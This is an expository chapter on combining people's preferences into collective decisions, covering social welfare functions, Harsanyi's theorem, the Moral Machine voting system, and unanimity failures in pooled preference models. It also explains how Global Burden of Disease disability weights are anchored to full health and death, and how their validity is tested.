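Suppose the service can spend a regional budget in three ways. Plan A expands the city hospital, plan C builds rural clinics, and plan B does some of each. The 55 per cent of voters who live in the city give A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. The 45 per cent who live in the countryside give them 0, 0.7 and 1.

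A wins under majority rule because the city voters prefer it to both other plans. A also has the highest Borda count. If a voter's first choice earns 2 points and her second choice 1, the plans average 1.10, 1.00 and 0.90 points.

Average utility chooses B, which scores 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.755, against 0.55 for A and 0.45 for C. B is also best for the worst-off group, which gets 0.7 under B and 0 under A or C. Majority rule and Borda use only the voters' rankings, so they treat the city's slight preference for A over B the same as the countryside's much stronger preference for B over A.

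A social welfare function is a rule that turns many people's utilities into one number. Examples include the average, the minimum and the Nash product, which raises each group's utility to the power of its population share and multiplies the results. The Nash product gives plan B a score of 0.753 and the other two plans 0.

### Comparing one voter's utilities with another's

Multiplying the city voters' utilities by three gives 3, 2.4 and 0. These voters would still make all the same choices. But A now averages 0.55 × 3 = 1.65, while B averages 0.55 × 2.4 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 1.635, so A wins. The same happens with any multiplier above about 2.9.

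To choose between the two sets of numbers, the service has to judge whether a city voter gains more from a move from B to A than a rural voter loses. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility. Changing the scales shows that each rule needs a different kind of comparison.

| Rule | Original utilities | City utilities tripled | 3 added to every rural utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, Borda | A | A | A |
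| Average | B | A | B |
| Nash product | B | B | A |
| Worst-off group | B | B | A |

Adding 3 to every rural utility means assuming that rural people are well off whatever the service does. This doesn't change how the plans rank by average utility, because all three averages rise by the same amount. The Nash product and the minimum switch to A, because the city voters are now the worse-off group. The average therefore requires a common unit, the Nash product requires a meaningful zero for each voter, and the minimum requires a comparison of who is worse off than whom. Majority rule and Borda require none of this, but they don't account for how much anyone cares.

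Analysts usually get a common unit by normalising, which means putting every voter's utilities on a standard scale. The simplest way is to set each voter's worst option to 0 and her best to 1, as in the original example. The result then depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes plan D, which closes the existing rural surgeries. Rural voters hate it so much that their scale becomes 0 for D, 0.7 for A, 0.91 for B and 1 for C. City voters put D at 0.5. A now averages 0.865 and B 0.850, so adding D has changed the winner from B to A, even though nobody ranks D first.

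Giving every voter's utilities the same standard deviation makes the result less sensitive to one extreme option, but it still assumes that everyone cares equally in total. By default, a fitted logit or probit model instead scales each voter's utilities by the noise in that voter's answers.

Money is another possible unit. Economists often average people's compensating variation, the amount a person could pay after a change and be exactly as well off as before. Rich people can pay more for the same benefit, so their preferences tend to count for more. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) gives this as one reason to look at the median payment as well as the mean.

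Each of these methods treats voters equally in some respect, such as range, spread, noise or pounds. The votes can't show which respect matters.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. It has three premises:

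- Each person's preferences follow expected utility theory, so she values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- Society's preferences follow expected utility theory too.
- Society respects unanimity (the Pareto principle): if everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society, and if everyone prefers one, so does society.

If all three hold, society's utility for an option x must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

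W(x) = w<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub>(x) + w<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub>(x) + … + w<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>(x) + a constant.

If two options give every person the same utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be as well. W can therefore depend only on the list of individual utilities. Under a fair coin toss between two options, each person's expected utility is halfway between her utilities for the two, and by the second premise society's is halfway too. W therefore always turns midpoints into midpoints, so it has to be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

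Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey note how Harsanyi's approach avoids Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no rule for combining rankings has every property one would want. Harsanyi restricts preferences to those that fit expected utility theory, and drops Arrow's requirement that society's ranking of two options not depend on any other options.

The usual objection to the first premise is that real people violate it. In Maurice Allais's example from 1953, many people prefer a guaranteed million to an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million, and no utility function can produce both choices. Utilities inferred from votes have a further problem, because the city voters' 0.8 for plan B would have to mean that they are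 indifferent between B and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of A and a 20 per cent chance of C. A survey that offers only guaranteed outcomes, as the Moral Machine did, can't test whether that is true.

Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Suppose B is unavailable and society considers A and C equally good. Many people would rather toss a coin than pick A, because the coin gives both groups a chance. Under expected utility theory, the coin toss can't be better than A or C. A defender of the premise can reply that fairness is part of the outcome and should be included in the utilities, but then the scenarios have to describe how a decision is made as well as its result.

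The Pareto principle is open to question because people can agree for incompatible reasons, though it looks the safest of the three. City and rural voters might both support a lottery for a new hospital because each group is sure it will win. At least one group is wrong, and it isn't obvious that society should follow a unanimous preference that depends on a mistake.

The theorem leaves the weights open, so accepting all its premises doesn't establish the plain average. Tripling the city's utilities has the same effect as tripling the city's weight. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, in which a person chooses without knowing who in society she will be. With a 55 per cent chance of living in the city, she would value B at 0.755 and choose it. But she must first compare life as a city voter with life as a rural one, which again requires an interpersonal comparison. Amartya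 Sen and John Weymark also objected that the theorem only shows how to represent society's preferences. A person's choices between lotteries fit many utility functions if the rule for valuing lotteries changes along with them, and the theorem doesn't show that Harsanyi's version measures well-being.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey propose a version of the Pareto principle in which both people and the planner choose with some randomness. If everyone would choose A more often than B, the planner must too. They show that this can justify judging a price change by the median person's gain, without comparing how strongly people feel. Using the median limits the influence of a few rich people with extreme valuations, but it doesn't protect minorities with strong preferences. In the choice between A and B, the median voter lives in the city and gains 0.2 from A, so the median favors A however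 much the countryside loses.

### Between the average and the worst-off

A service that cares about inequality doesn't have to go all the way to the minimum. The power mean contains the average, the Nash product and the minimum as special cases:

M<sub>p</sub> = (w<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + w<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>,

where the weights add up to 1 and the utilities are positive. Setting p = 1 gives the average. As p falls towards 0, the power mean approaches the Nash product, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. A lower p therefore puts more emphasis on people who are badly off.

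In the original example, B wins for every p below about 2.1, so only a rule that favours inequality would choose A. Tripling the city's utilities gives A a narrow lead at p = 1, but that lead is gone by p = 0.9. Someone who is unsure about the scales but mildly averse to inequality could therefore choose B with some confidence.

The exponent is an ethical choice, but an official may already be making it implicitly. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) tries to infer it from past decisions, such as closing schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. The method takes the utilities each decision gave the people affected and searches for the exponent and weights that best explain the official's choices. The number of decisions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people if the weights are known, and slightly faster than the number of people if they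 aren't.

The researchers tested the method with utility functions that an earlier project had fitted for 18 people involved in a food-donation service. They simulated the decisions, using exponents and weights they had chosen. The estimated weights got closer to the true ones as decisions became more numerous and less noisy, but the exponent was harder to estimate when it was negative. The test shows that the method can recover a power mean from decisions that follow one, but because the decisions were simulated, it isn't evidence that any real official's decisions do.

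We can infer little from a single decision. An official who picks A over B might be using an exponent above 2.1, or might be averaging the utilities but giving the city more than 78 per cent of the weight. Decisions with other patterns of gains and losses can help us tell which explanation is right. But we can't use any decision to distinguish a high weight on city voters from a belief that their utilities should be on a larger scale, because both have the same effect in the formula.

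### A system that votes for 1.3 million people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built the most complete system of this kind, using the Moral Machine's questions about whom a driverless car should spare. They meant it for cases where every technical way of avoiding an accident has failed and the law does not determine what the car should do. The system has four steps.

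1. Collect pairwise comparisons from many voters. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people.
2. Fit a separate probit model to each voter's answers, with a linear utility function and its own list of weights, β.
3. Average the 1.3 million lists into a single list, which defines a summary model.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, score each alternative with the averaged weights and choose the highest.

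Step 3 uses averaging because a car can't consult a million models in a split second. Ideally, the summary model would reproduce the mix of rankings that the individual models generate. The researchers found no straightforward way to do that, so they matched the average utilities instead.

They then proved a theorem that seems to make the choice of voting rule unimportant. It covers every rule that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike, and never penalises an alternative for moving up in someone's ranking. Majority-based rules, Borda and most other familiar methods qualify. When applied to the summary model, every rule the theorem covers makes the alternative with the highest average utility a winner.

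The proof works because the summary model describes a single voter with noise. If a ranking places an alternative that is better for her above a worse one, swapping the two never makes the ranking more likely. So for every ranking that favours the worse alternative, the ranking with the two swapped favours the better one and is at least as likely. No reasonable rule can therefore prefer the worse alternative.

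This matching fails when voters disagree. Suppose the utilities of plans A, B and C are ten times as large as in the original example, measured in units of the noise in a comparison, so that voters seldom choose against their own preferences. B then gets only 46 per cent of the vote against A, and majority rule and Borda both choose A. Averaging the voters' utilities produces a summary voter with utilities of 5.5, 7.55 and 4.5, who picks B over A 98 per cent of the time. When applied to this summary voter, every rule in the theorem chooses B, including majority rule and Borda. This is because step 3 settles the voters' disagreement in favour of the plan with the highest average utility before any voting rule is applied.

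Averaging does have the advantage that removing a losing alternative never changes the choice, whereas under Borda it can, as in the earlier hospital car park example. A car that faces a different set of alternatives each time would therefore choose inconsistently under Borda.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested steps 2 and 3 separately. For step 2, they simulated 20 voters with ten features and checked how often the fitted models gave the same Borda winner as the true ones. The winners matched in 84.3 per cent of cases with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4 per cent with 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6 and 88.2 per cent.

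For step 3, they compared the summary model's choices with those made by applying Borda to the individual models. In simulations, agreement rose to 93.9 per cent as the number of voters grew. On the Moral Machine data, it was 98.2 per cent for dilemmas with two alternatives, declining to 95.1 per cent for ten. Averaging the models therefore seldom changed the choice Borda would make on this data. These figures don't measure how well the system predicts what people would choose, because both methods use the same fitted models and would share their mistakes.

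Those models may be unreliable because each voter gave only about 14 answers, while each model has 23 features. One of these, the total number of characters, is the sum of 20 others, so a linear model can't estimate its weight separately. With fewer answers than features, separation is likely, and the size of a voter's weights depends on where the software stops or on any penalty the analyst adds. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few, and suggest hierarchical models, which treat voters' weights as draws from a common distribution, as a remedy. They also expect much of the noise from hasty or poorly informed answers to cancel out when the models are combined. Random errors in the direction of voters' weights do cancel, but errors in the size of those weights change how much each voter counts.

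Consistent voters count for more even when there are plenty of answers, because the model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone. Someone who spares the young in 99 per cent of otherwise equal dilemmas gets a weight of 2.33 on youth, while someone who does so in 70 per cent gets 0.52. The first voter therefore outweighs four people who spare the old 70 per cent of the time. That may be right if her consistency reflects a stronger conviction, but it is harder to defend if she followed a simple rule while the others thought about each case.

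### When the fitted function overrules everyone

Averaging separate models also preserves unanimous preferences, because if every voter's weights rank one programme above another, so do the average weights. A pooled linear model can reverse a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this reversal can happen with the logit model and a broad family of other fitting methods.

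Their construction needs only two features. Suppose two thirds of voters like both features equally, while the rest dislike the first and don't care about the second. Three plans have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority ranks them in that order and the minority in reverse. If voters compare each pair equally often, the pooled logit model gives the first feature a weight of 0.47 and the second a weight of 0.

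Each plan now gets a near-copy. The copy of (0, 0) has a tiny amount less of the first feature and twice that amount more of the second. The majority prefers the copy because the gain outweighs the loss, and the minority prefers it because it has less of the first feature, which they dislike. The pooled model still ranks the copy below the original, since adding such close copies barely changes the weights. Misranking this pair barely worsens the model's fit, while changing the weights would make it fit the larger differences worse.

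Here the two plans are nearly identical, so choosing the worse one does little harm. The bigger problem for a public body would be explaining why it chose a plan that everyone ranked lower.

Ge and colleagues proposed a fix that fills a ranking from the top down. For each position, it goes through the plans, starting with those that win the most head-to-head majority votes, and picks the first that a linear function could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. If a linear function can agree with the majority on every pair, the resulting ranking does too. But the method assumes that a linear function fits each voter's own ranking, and like other majority-based rules it ignores strength of preference.

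*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that a more flexible utility function isn't enough, because polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks can fail in the same way. It also shows that a pooled linear fit does respect unanimity if the comparisons put to voters cover all mixtures of features evenly and the differences between alternatives are equally large. The fitted logit weights then point along the average of the voters' directions, which can't contradict a unanimous preference. The fit can still overrule a majority, and unanimity can fail again if the differences vary in size.

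Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, accept the questions as they are and let each alternative's score depart from the linear formula. They look for the smallest total correction that satisfies all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as can be satisfied together. A correction for one alternative can't be applied to a new one, so in a second version they look for weights that violate fewer of these preferences without corrections, even if the total correction is larger. On one set of real preference data, those weights alone violated 16.12 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear logit fit, so most of the violations remained for any alternative that voters had not seen.

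*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) replaces the logit likelihood with other formulas that imitate particular voting rules, including one that counts head-to-head victories. Its table lists the standard logit model as respecting unanimity. This is true when each alternative has its own free score, but not when a few features determine all the scores.

### What minorities get

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging weights affects minorities. They modelled two groups, with everyone in a group agreeing with the rest of that group, gave both groups weights of the same length, and counted how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. Even if everyone answers truthfully, the minority wins less than its share. By their formulas, a minority of 30 per cent wins 26 per cent of disputes when the groups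 disagree on half of all pairs, and 13 per cent when they disagree on five pairs in six.

Counting how many disputes a minority wins overstates the unfairness, though. With averaged weights, a 30 per cent minority loses most disputes but wins those where it has far more at stake, meaning that its utility gap between the two options is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times the majority's. Whether that is fair depends on whether a minority is owed a share of the decisions or only equal concern for its interests.

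The results are worse when voters answer strategically. In the worked example, city voters can claim that B is worth 0 to them instead of 0.8. B's average falls to 0.315, and A wins with 0.55. Rural voters can respond by rating B at 1, but that raises B's average only to 0.45. Feffer and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average equals its own true weights. In any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, no stable outcome exists.

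Voters can do this without conspiring, but they need to know roughly how large the groups are and where the average lies. A few dozen stakeholders who vote repeatedly on the same service might know both, while visitors to a website who answer a few random dilemmas probably know neither.

Other rules have weaknesses too. Under Borda, rural voters can make B win by ranking it first, which raises its score to 1.45 points against A's 1.10. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean gives individual voters no reason to lie, but when the members of each group agree with each other, the majority wins every dispute, even if everyone is truthful.

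Random dictatorship draws one voter at random and follows her preferences. Voters gain nothing by lying, and each group gets a share of decisions proportional to its size, but both groups can end up worse off than under a compromise. In the worked example, this method chooses A 55 per cent of the time and C 45 per cent, which gives city voters an expected utility of 0.55 and rural voters 0.45. Plan B would give them 0.8 and 0.7.

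Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that random dictatorship also needs more information than pairwise totals provide. In the worked example, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each with 55 per cent. A different population would produce the same totals: 45 per cent rank the plans B, C, A, 45 per cent A, C, B, and 10 per cent A, B, C. Nobody in that population puts C first, so the random draw should choose B 45 per cent of the time and never choose C. Kim and colleagues instead work out which shares of first choices are consistent with the totals. They use that range to give each group at least some representation and to limit what a group can gain by lying, neither of which Borda guarantees.

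A minority can also have the power to block options instead of a share of the wins. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) propose that a group with 45 per cent of the voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer more than 55 per cent of the options to it. The larger the group, the fewer options it must prefer to the one it blocks. Suppose rural voters find A unacceptable and city voters find C unacceptable. Each group prefers the other two plans to the one it objects to, so rural voters block A, city voters block C, and only B remains. If rural voters were 30 per cent of the total, they would have to prefer more than 70 per cent of the options to A, so they could not block it. The service would then need another rule to choose between A and B.

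## Giving the scores a unit and a zero

Suppose the health service has combined its voters' preferences into one list of probit scores for illnesses. The zero and unit of those scores are arbitrary, as in any model of this kind, so the service can tell which of two illnesses is worse, but not how many cases of an illness are as bad as one death.

To choose between curing 100 people of one illness and 300 of another, the service has to know how far each illness is from full health. To compare either cure with saving lives, it also has to place death on the scale. To decide whether any of these is worth the cost, it needs an exchange rate between health and money.

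### Placing full health and death

Suppose the probit scores are 0 for full health, −0.4 for a mild illness, −1.6 for a severe illness and −2.0 for death. Anchoring sets full health to 0 and death to 1, then places everything else in proportion:

weight = (score of full health − score of illness) / (score of full health − score of death)

The mild illness gets a weight of 0.4/2.0 = 0.2 and the severe one 1.6/2.0 = 0.8. Curing 100 people of the severe illness for ten years therefore gains 800 healthy years, as much as giving 80 people ten more years of life.

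Tripling all four scores, or adding 5 to each, leaves the weights unchanged, but changing only death's score alters them. If death scored −4.0, the weights would be 0.1 and 0.4. The severe illness would still be four times as bad as the mild one, but every treatment programme would be worth half as much relative to programmes that save lives.

The formula also assumes that equal steps in score are equal losses of health. An analyst could instead rescale the chance that each state beats death in a pairwise comparison. With the scores above, full health beats death 97.7 per cent of the time, the mild illness 94.5 per cent and the severe illness 65.5 per cent. Setting full health to 0 and death (at 50 per cent) to 1 gives weights of 0.07 for the mild illness and 0.67 for the severe one. The severe illness is now ten times as bad as the mild one instead of four times. The votes fit both versions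 equally well, so choosing between a straight-line and a curved conversion from scores to weights requires other evidence.

### Sources of a unit

Noise in people's choices is the easiest source of a unit, because any survey of pairwise comparisons already contains it. The unit is then the typical size of the noise, which the model assumes to be the same for every pair. If voters find two mental illnesses harder to compare than two broken bones, the estimated gap between the mental illnesses will be too small.

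Gambles provide a unit that doesn't depend on noise. In what health economists call the standard gamble, a person chooses between staying blind and having an operation that cures blindness with probability p and otherwise kills the patient. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, the operation has an expected utility of p. Someone who is indifferent between the two options at p = 0.85 therefore gives blindness a utility of 0.85, or a weight of 0.15.

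Real people don't switch cleanly at one probability. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people repeat their own risky choices only about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. In their model, a person chooses gamble X over gamble Y with probability

F((E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)])/σ),

where E[u(X)] is the expected utility of X, F is the logit curve and σ is the size of the noise. They fix the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and of the best at 1, then estimate σ and the utilities in between together, by maximum likelihood.

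For example, suppose someone who faces the choice repeatedly refuses the operation 80 per cent of the time when the chance of a cure is 0.7, and 40 per cent of the time when it is 0.9. If v is the utility of blindness and σ is the scale of the noise, then (v − 0.7)/σ = ln 4 = 1.39 and (v − 0.9)/σ = ln(2/3) = −0.41, so σ = 0.11 and v = 0.85. An ordinary logit model can't separate the noise from the size of the utilities, but here the known probabilities set the scale of the utilities, so we can estimate both.

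Chen and Liu designed the method for money. They also require that utility rises with the amount, that each extra pound adds no more than the one before, and that utility never rises too steeply. Under these conditions a computer can find the best fit as reliably as for an ordinary logit model. Illnesses have no natural order, as sums of money do, so only the fixed end points carry over directly. Their numerical tests use a simulated investor built to follow expected utility theory. Allais's example showed that real people often don't follow it. Someone who refuses any operation that might kill her, even one to cure blindness, will seem to think blindness hardly matters.

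The time trade-off avoids the gamble. A respondent chooses between ten years with an illness and a shorter time in full health. If she is indifferent at eight years, the weight is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. This assumes that she values every year equally. If she discounts later years by 5 per cent a year, the same answer implies a weight of 0.16.

In trade-offs against numbers of people, such as the person trade-off, respondents judge how many cases of an illness are as bad as a given number of deaths. These methods assume that benefits add up across people and that the respondent thinks only about the total. A respondent who always puts saving lives first will again seem to consider the illness trivial.

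Including a price in each option lets us measure utility in money. Suppose the service adds a yearly tax to each programme, and the logit weights are 0.52 per hundred people saved from death, 0.13 per hundred saved from blindness and −0.04 per pound of tax. These weights imply that each voter would pay £13 a year to save a hundred people from death and £3.25 a year to save a hundred from blindness. The noise level cancels because these values are ratios of weights, but voters have to believe they would really pay. If they ignore the tax, its weight falls towards zero and the implied value of everything else becomes enormous.

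These methods give different numbers. In *Review of disability weight studies*, Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014) compared 22 sets of weights and found values for severe depression from 0.147 to 0.83. The studies also differed in their judges and in how they described and divided up the illnesses, so the valuation method explains only part of that range. In nine of the studies, the judges valued a few health states using a trade-off and then placed the rest between them.

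### The Global Burden of Disease weights

The Global Burden of Disease study anchored its weights in a similar way, using pairwise comparisons for all 220 health states and a trade-off for a few of them. The 2010 survey by Salomon and colleagues asked people in households and on a website which of two people was healthier. Each household respondent judged 15 pairs drawn from 108 lifelong conditions. The descriptions, at most 35 words long, covered symptoms and what the person could do, and mostly left out the name of the disease. Those for drug dependence named the drugs, and the researchers suspect that this raised the weights.

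The probit model gave each of the 220 states its own score, but neither full health nor death was among them, so the scores had no natural end points.

One of the four versions of the web survey included population health equivalence questions about 30 of the states, to connect the scores to death. Each question asks which of two programmes produces the greater health benefit. The first prevents 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills them quickly. The second prevents a larger number of people, between 1,500 and 10,000, from getting an illness that isn't fatal but lasts for life. If the two programmes seem equal when the second prevents 5,000 cases, each case is a fifth as bad as a death, and the illness has a weight of 0.2.

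Salomon and colleagues estimated weights for the 30 states from these answers, then fitted a straight line between the probit scores and the log-odds of the weights, ln(w/(1 − w)). Plotting the weights against the scores turns this line into an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 0 or 1. If each step in score triples the odds, a weight of 0.01 rises to 0.03, 0.08, 0.21 and 0.45 in successive steps. At the mild end, each step nearly triples the weight but adds little to it.

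The mild weights depend heavily on this curve. A respondent who gives an illness a weight of 0.05 and one who gives it 0.01 should both choose the life-saving programme every time, since even 10,000 cases would be less bad than 1,000 deaths. Yet 58 of the 220 published weights are below 0.05. The researchers chose the log-odds form based on earlier evidence about how such weights are distributed, and a different curve could have made these weights several times larger or smaller without contradicting any individual answer.

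The weights enter policy through the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which adds two kinds of loss:

- Years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the standard number of years remaining at the age of death.
- Years lived with disability are the number of people with a condition multiplied by its weight.

At the 2010 weight of 0.033, 10,000 people with complete hearing loss together lose 330 years of healthy life each year, equal to about eight deaths of people with 40 years left to live.

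Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, revised 30 of the descriptions and pooled the earlier answers with those of 30,660 Europeans. After they added that people with severe hearing loss have difficulty communicating and relating to others, the weight for complete hearing loss rose to 0.215. At that weight, the same 10,000 people account for 2,150 lost years, or about 54 deaths. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296. The old and new weights for the 185 states that kept their descriptions had a correlation of 0.992.

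The pooled data also allowed a test of whether duration affects the scores. Some respondents imagined both conditions lasting for life, and others imagined both lasting a week. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.981, which is some support for using one weight for short and long illnesses. But both people in a pair were always ill for the same length of time, so respondents never had to compare a short severe illness with a long mild one. Multiplying a weight by time, as in the DALY calculation, involves that comparison.

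### One survey's link to death

Researchers in several countries have repeated the survey, and most of them had trouble with the anchoring. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* reports the first large attempt, in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Someone who gives an illness a weight of 0.3 should switch to preventing it when the number of cases rises from 3,000 to 5,000. But when the number rose from 1,500 to 10,000, the share choosing to prevent the illness went up by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on education. The paper notes that one would expect this if many people answered at random.

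Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, had the same problem with 37,318 members of a Japanese online panel. About half chose each programme, however severe the illness. The 2010 web respondents had done better, perhaps because they were volunteers interested in the subject. They were also far from typical, as 93 per cent had higher education and 44 per cent lived in the United States.

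Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) tried the time trade-off instead in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*. They interviewed 677 people in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town, about 51 health states, and used the time trade-off for ten of the states. Its results ran in the opposite direction to those of the pairwise comparisons. A treated spinal injury at the neck had a weight of 0.700 by the time trade-off and 0.306 by the comparisons, while an untreated leg amputation had weights of 0.052 and 0.504.

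All three teams fell back on the 2010 anchor. The Japanese team reused the 2010 equivalence answers. The European and Cape Town teams fitted a flexible curve from their own probit scores to the published 2010 weights and read their new weights off the curve. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024) did the same with the 2013 weights, which also rest on the 2010 equivalence answers. If Dutch people considered every illness half as bad, relative to death, as the 2010 respondents considered it, this procedure could not detect the difference.

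South Korea is the exception because Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, put "full health" and "being dead" into the pairwise comparisons as two more health states, so they needed no separate anchoring question. They surveyed 2,728 people in person and 3,188 online, and also tried the equivalence questions, a rating scale from 0 to 100 and the standard gamble.

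| | 2010 global weights | Korea: comparisons with full health and death | Korea: comparisons and equivalence questions | Korea: rating scale | Korea: standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild acute infection | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.208 |
| Terminal illness, with medication | 0.508 | 0.733 | 0.376 | 0.637 | 0.443 |
| States with a weight below 0.4 | 85.5% | 30.0% | 98.6% | 22.3% | 85.0% |
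| Correlation with 2010 global weights | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The two Korean methods based on comparisons have the same correlation with the global weights, yet they imply very different policies. By the 2010 global weights, losing a year of life is as bad as 200 years of mild infection. By the Korean weights, it is as bad as nine years under one method and four under the other. Stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change a correlation, so a correlation can't show whether two countries agree on how many years of illness are as bad as losing a year of life.

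Ock and colleagues preferred the version that used comparisons alone, partly because it spread the weights most evenly between 0 and 1. An even spread is weak evidence, since illnesses need not be evenly spaced. A state described as having no problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or mood got a weight of 0.116 when it should be close to 0. The method also relies on comparisons with a dead person. Attentive voters should answer these almost unanimously, so the estimated distance to death depends on the few who disagree or misclick.

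### Whether one set of weights fits every country

The replications are more informative about how people rank illnesses by severity. In the 2010 study, each survey's scores correlated with the pooled scores at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues took this as strong evidence of common values. But a list that runs from mild anaemia to terminal cancer will produce a high correlation as long as people agree about the extremes.

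Weights can differ greatly even when their correlation is high. The Japanese weights had a correlation of 0.88 with the 2013 weights, yet 55 of 226 states differed by more than a factor of two, and 41 of those had the higher weight in Japan. An amputated toe had a weight of 0.080 in Japan, 13 times the 2013 weight of 0.006. The ratio for blindness was smaller, at 0.427 to 0.187, but the absolute difference was larger and adds 2,400 lost years of healthy life each year for every 10,000 blind people. Mental illnesses and substance use tended to have lower weights in Japan.

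Some of these differences probably come from translation. The Japanese weight for a moderate infection was eight times the global one and also higher than the Japanese weight for a severe infection, which makes little sense as a judgement about health. The pattern for injuries and sight is harder to explain this way. Nomura and colleagues point to a 1999 study of 14 countries in which Japanese informants also ranked amputation and blindness relatively high and depression relatively low. In South Korea, blindness got almost the same weight as terminal illness with medication (0.708 and 0.733), while in the 2010 global weights it got less than half as much.

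The Dutch evidence is more ambiguous. Haagsma and Charalampous surveyed 3,994 people and found a correlation of 0.942 with the European weights, but 76 of 140 Dutch weights fell outside the European uncertainty intervals. Those intervals are narrow, though. For example, the Dutch weight for moderate depression, 0.400, is outside the European interval of 0.248 to 0.341 but inside the 2013 global one of 0.267 to 0.531. Still, Dutch scores had already differed somewhat in the European survey. Their correlations with the other three countries' scores were 0.86 to 0.89, while the correlations among those three were at least 0.93. Within the Netherlands, age, gender, education and chronic illness made almost no difference to the scores.

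Among the replications that borrowed an anchor, Cape Town's weights differed most from the global ones, with a correlation of about 0.66. Neethling and colleagues concluded that people in Lavender Hill valued physical mobility above cognitive functioning. An untreated forearm fracture, for example, had a weight of 0.488, against 0.043 in the 2010 estimates used for comparison. But severe intellectual disability also had a much lower weight than borderline intellectual disability (0.040 against 0.304), and blindness had a lower weight than moderate vision loss. These reversals suggest that many respondents misread the descriptions or answered carelessly, so the survey is weaker evidence of different values than the Japanese one.

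Even if values differ between countries, using the same weights everywhere makes DALYs easier to compare, because differences then reflect how many people are ill or dying and not how each population judges illness. The global weights are the most widely used set, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Nomura and colleagues recommend keeping a common set for international comparisons but suggest that the Japanese weights may suit decisions within Japan better. If a Japanese ministry took this advice, it would use Japanese judgements about which illnesses are worse, but the rate at which it traded illness against death would still come from the volunteers who answered the 2010 web survey.

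## Testing whether the inferred values are valid

A full set of anchored scores lets a health service compare any two programmes, but the scores may not reflect what its voters value. No one can observe a voter's true utilities, so analysts have to test the scores indirectly. They can check whether the scores predict answers that weren't used to fit them, whether voters give the same answers when asked again, whether the scores match what voters say they value, whether another question format gives the same scores, and whether voters' real choices agree with the scores. These tests run roughly from weakest to strongest. *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,279 choice experiments from 2018 to 2023 and concluded that researchers too often overlook validity tests.

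### Predicting answers left out of the fitting

The easiest test is to predict answers that were held back from the fitting, because it needs no new data. Good predictions show that the answers follow a pattern and that the model has captured it, but the pattern may not reflect the voters' values. For example, someone might always choose the patient with more children just because it saves time. Their answers would be very easy to predict, even if that rule doesn't match what they value.

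The accuracy of a model of one person's choices should be judged against how often models of different people agree and how consistent that person's own choices are. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) fitted a separate model to each participant's choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. Models of two different people agreed on 73 to 80 per cent of all possible pairs on average, depending on the study and the type of model. A model that predicts 75 per cent of one participant's choices may therefore capture little that is specific to her. Her own consistency also limits how accurate a model can be. If she picks the same patient 86 per cent of the time when she sees a pair repeatedly, no model can be expected to predict more than 86 per cent of her answers to that pair.

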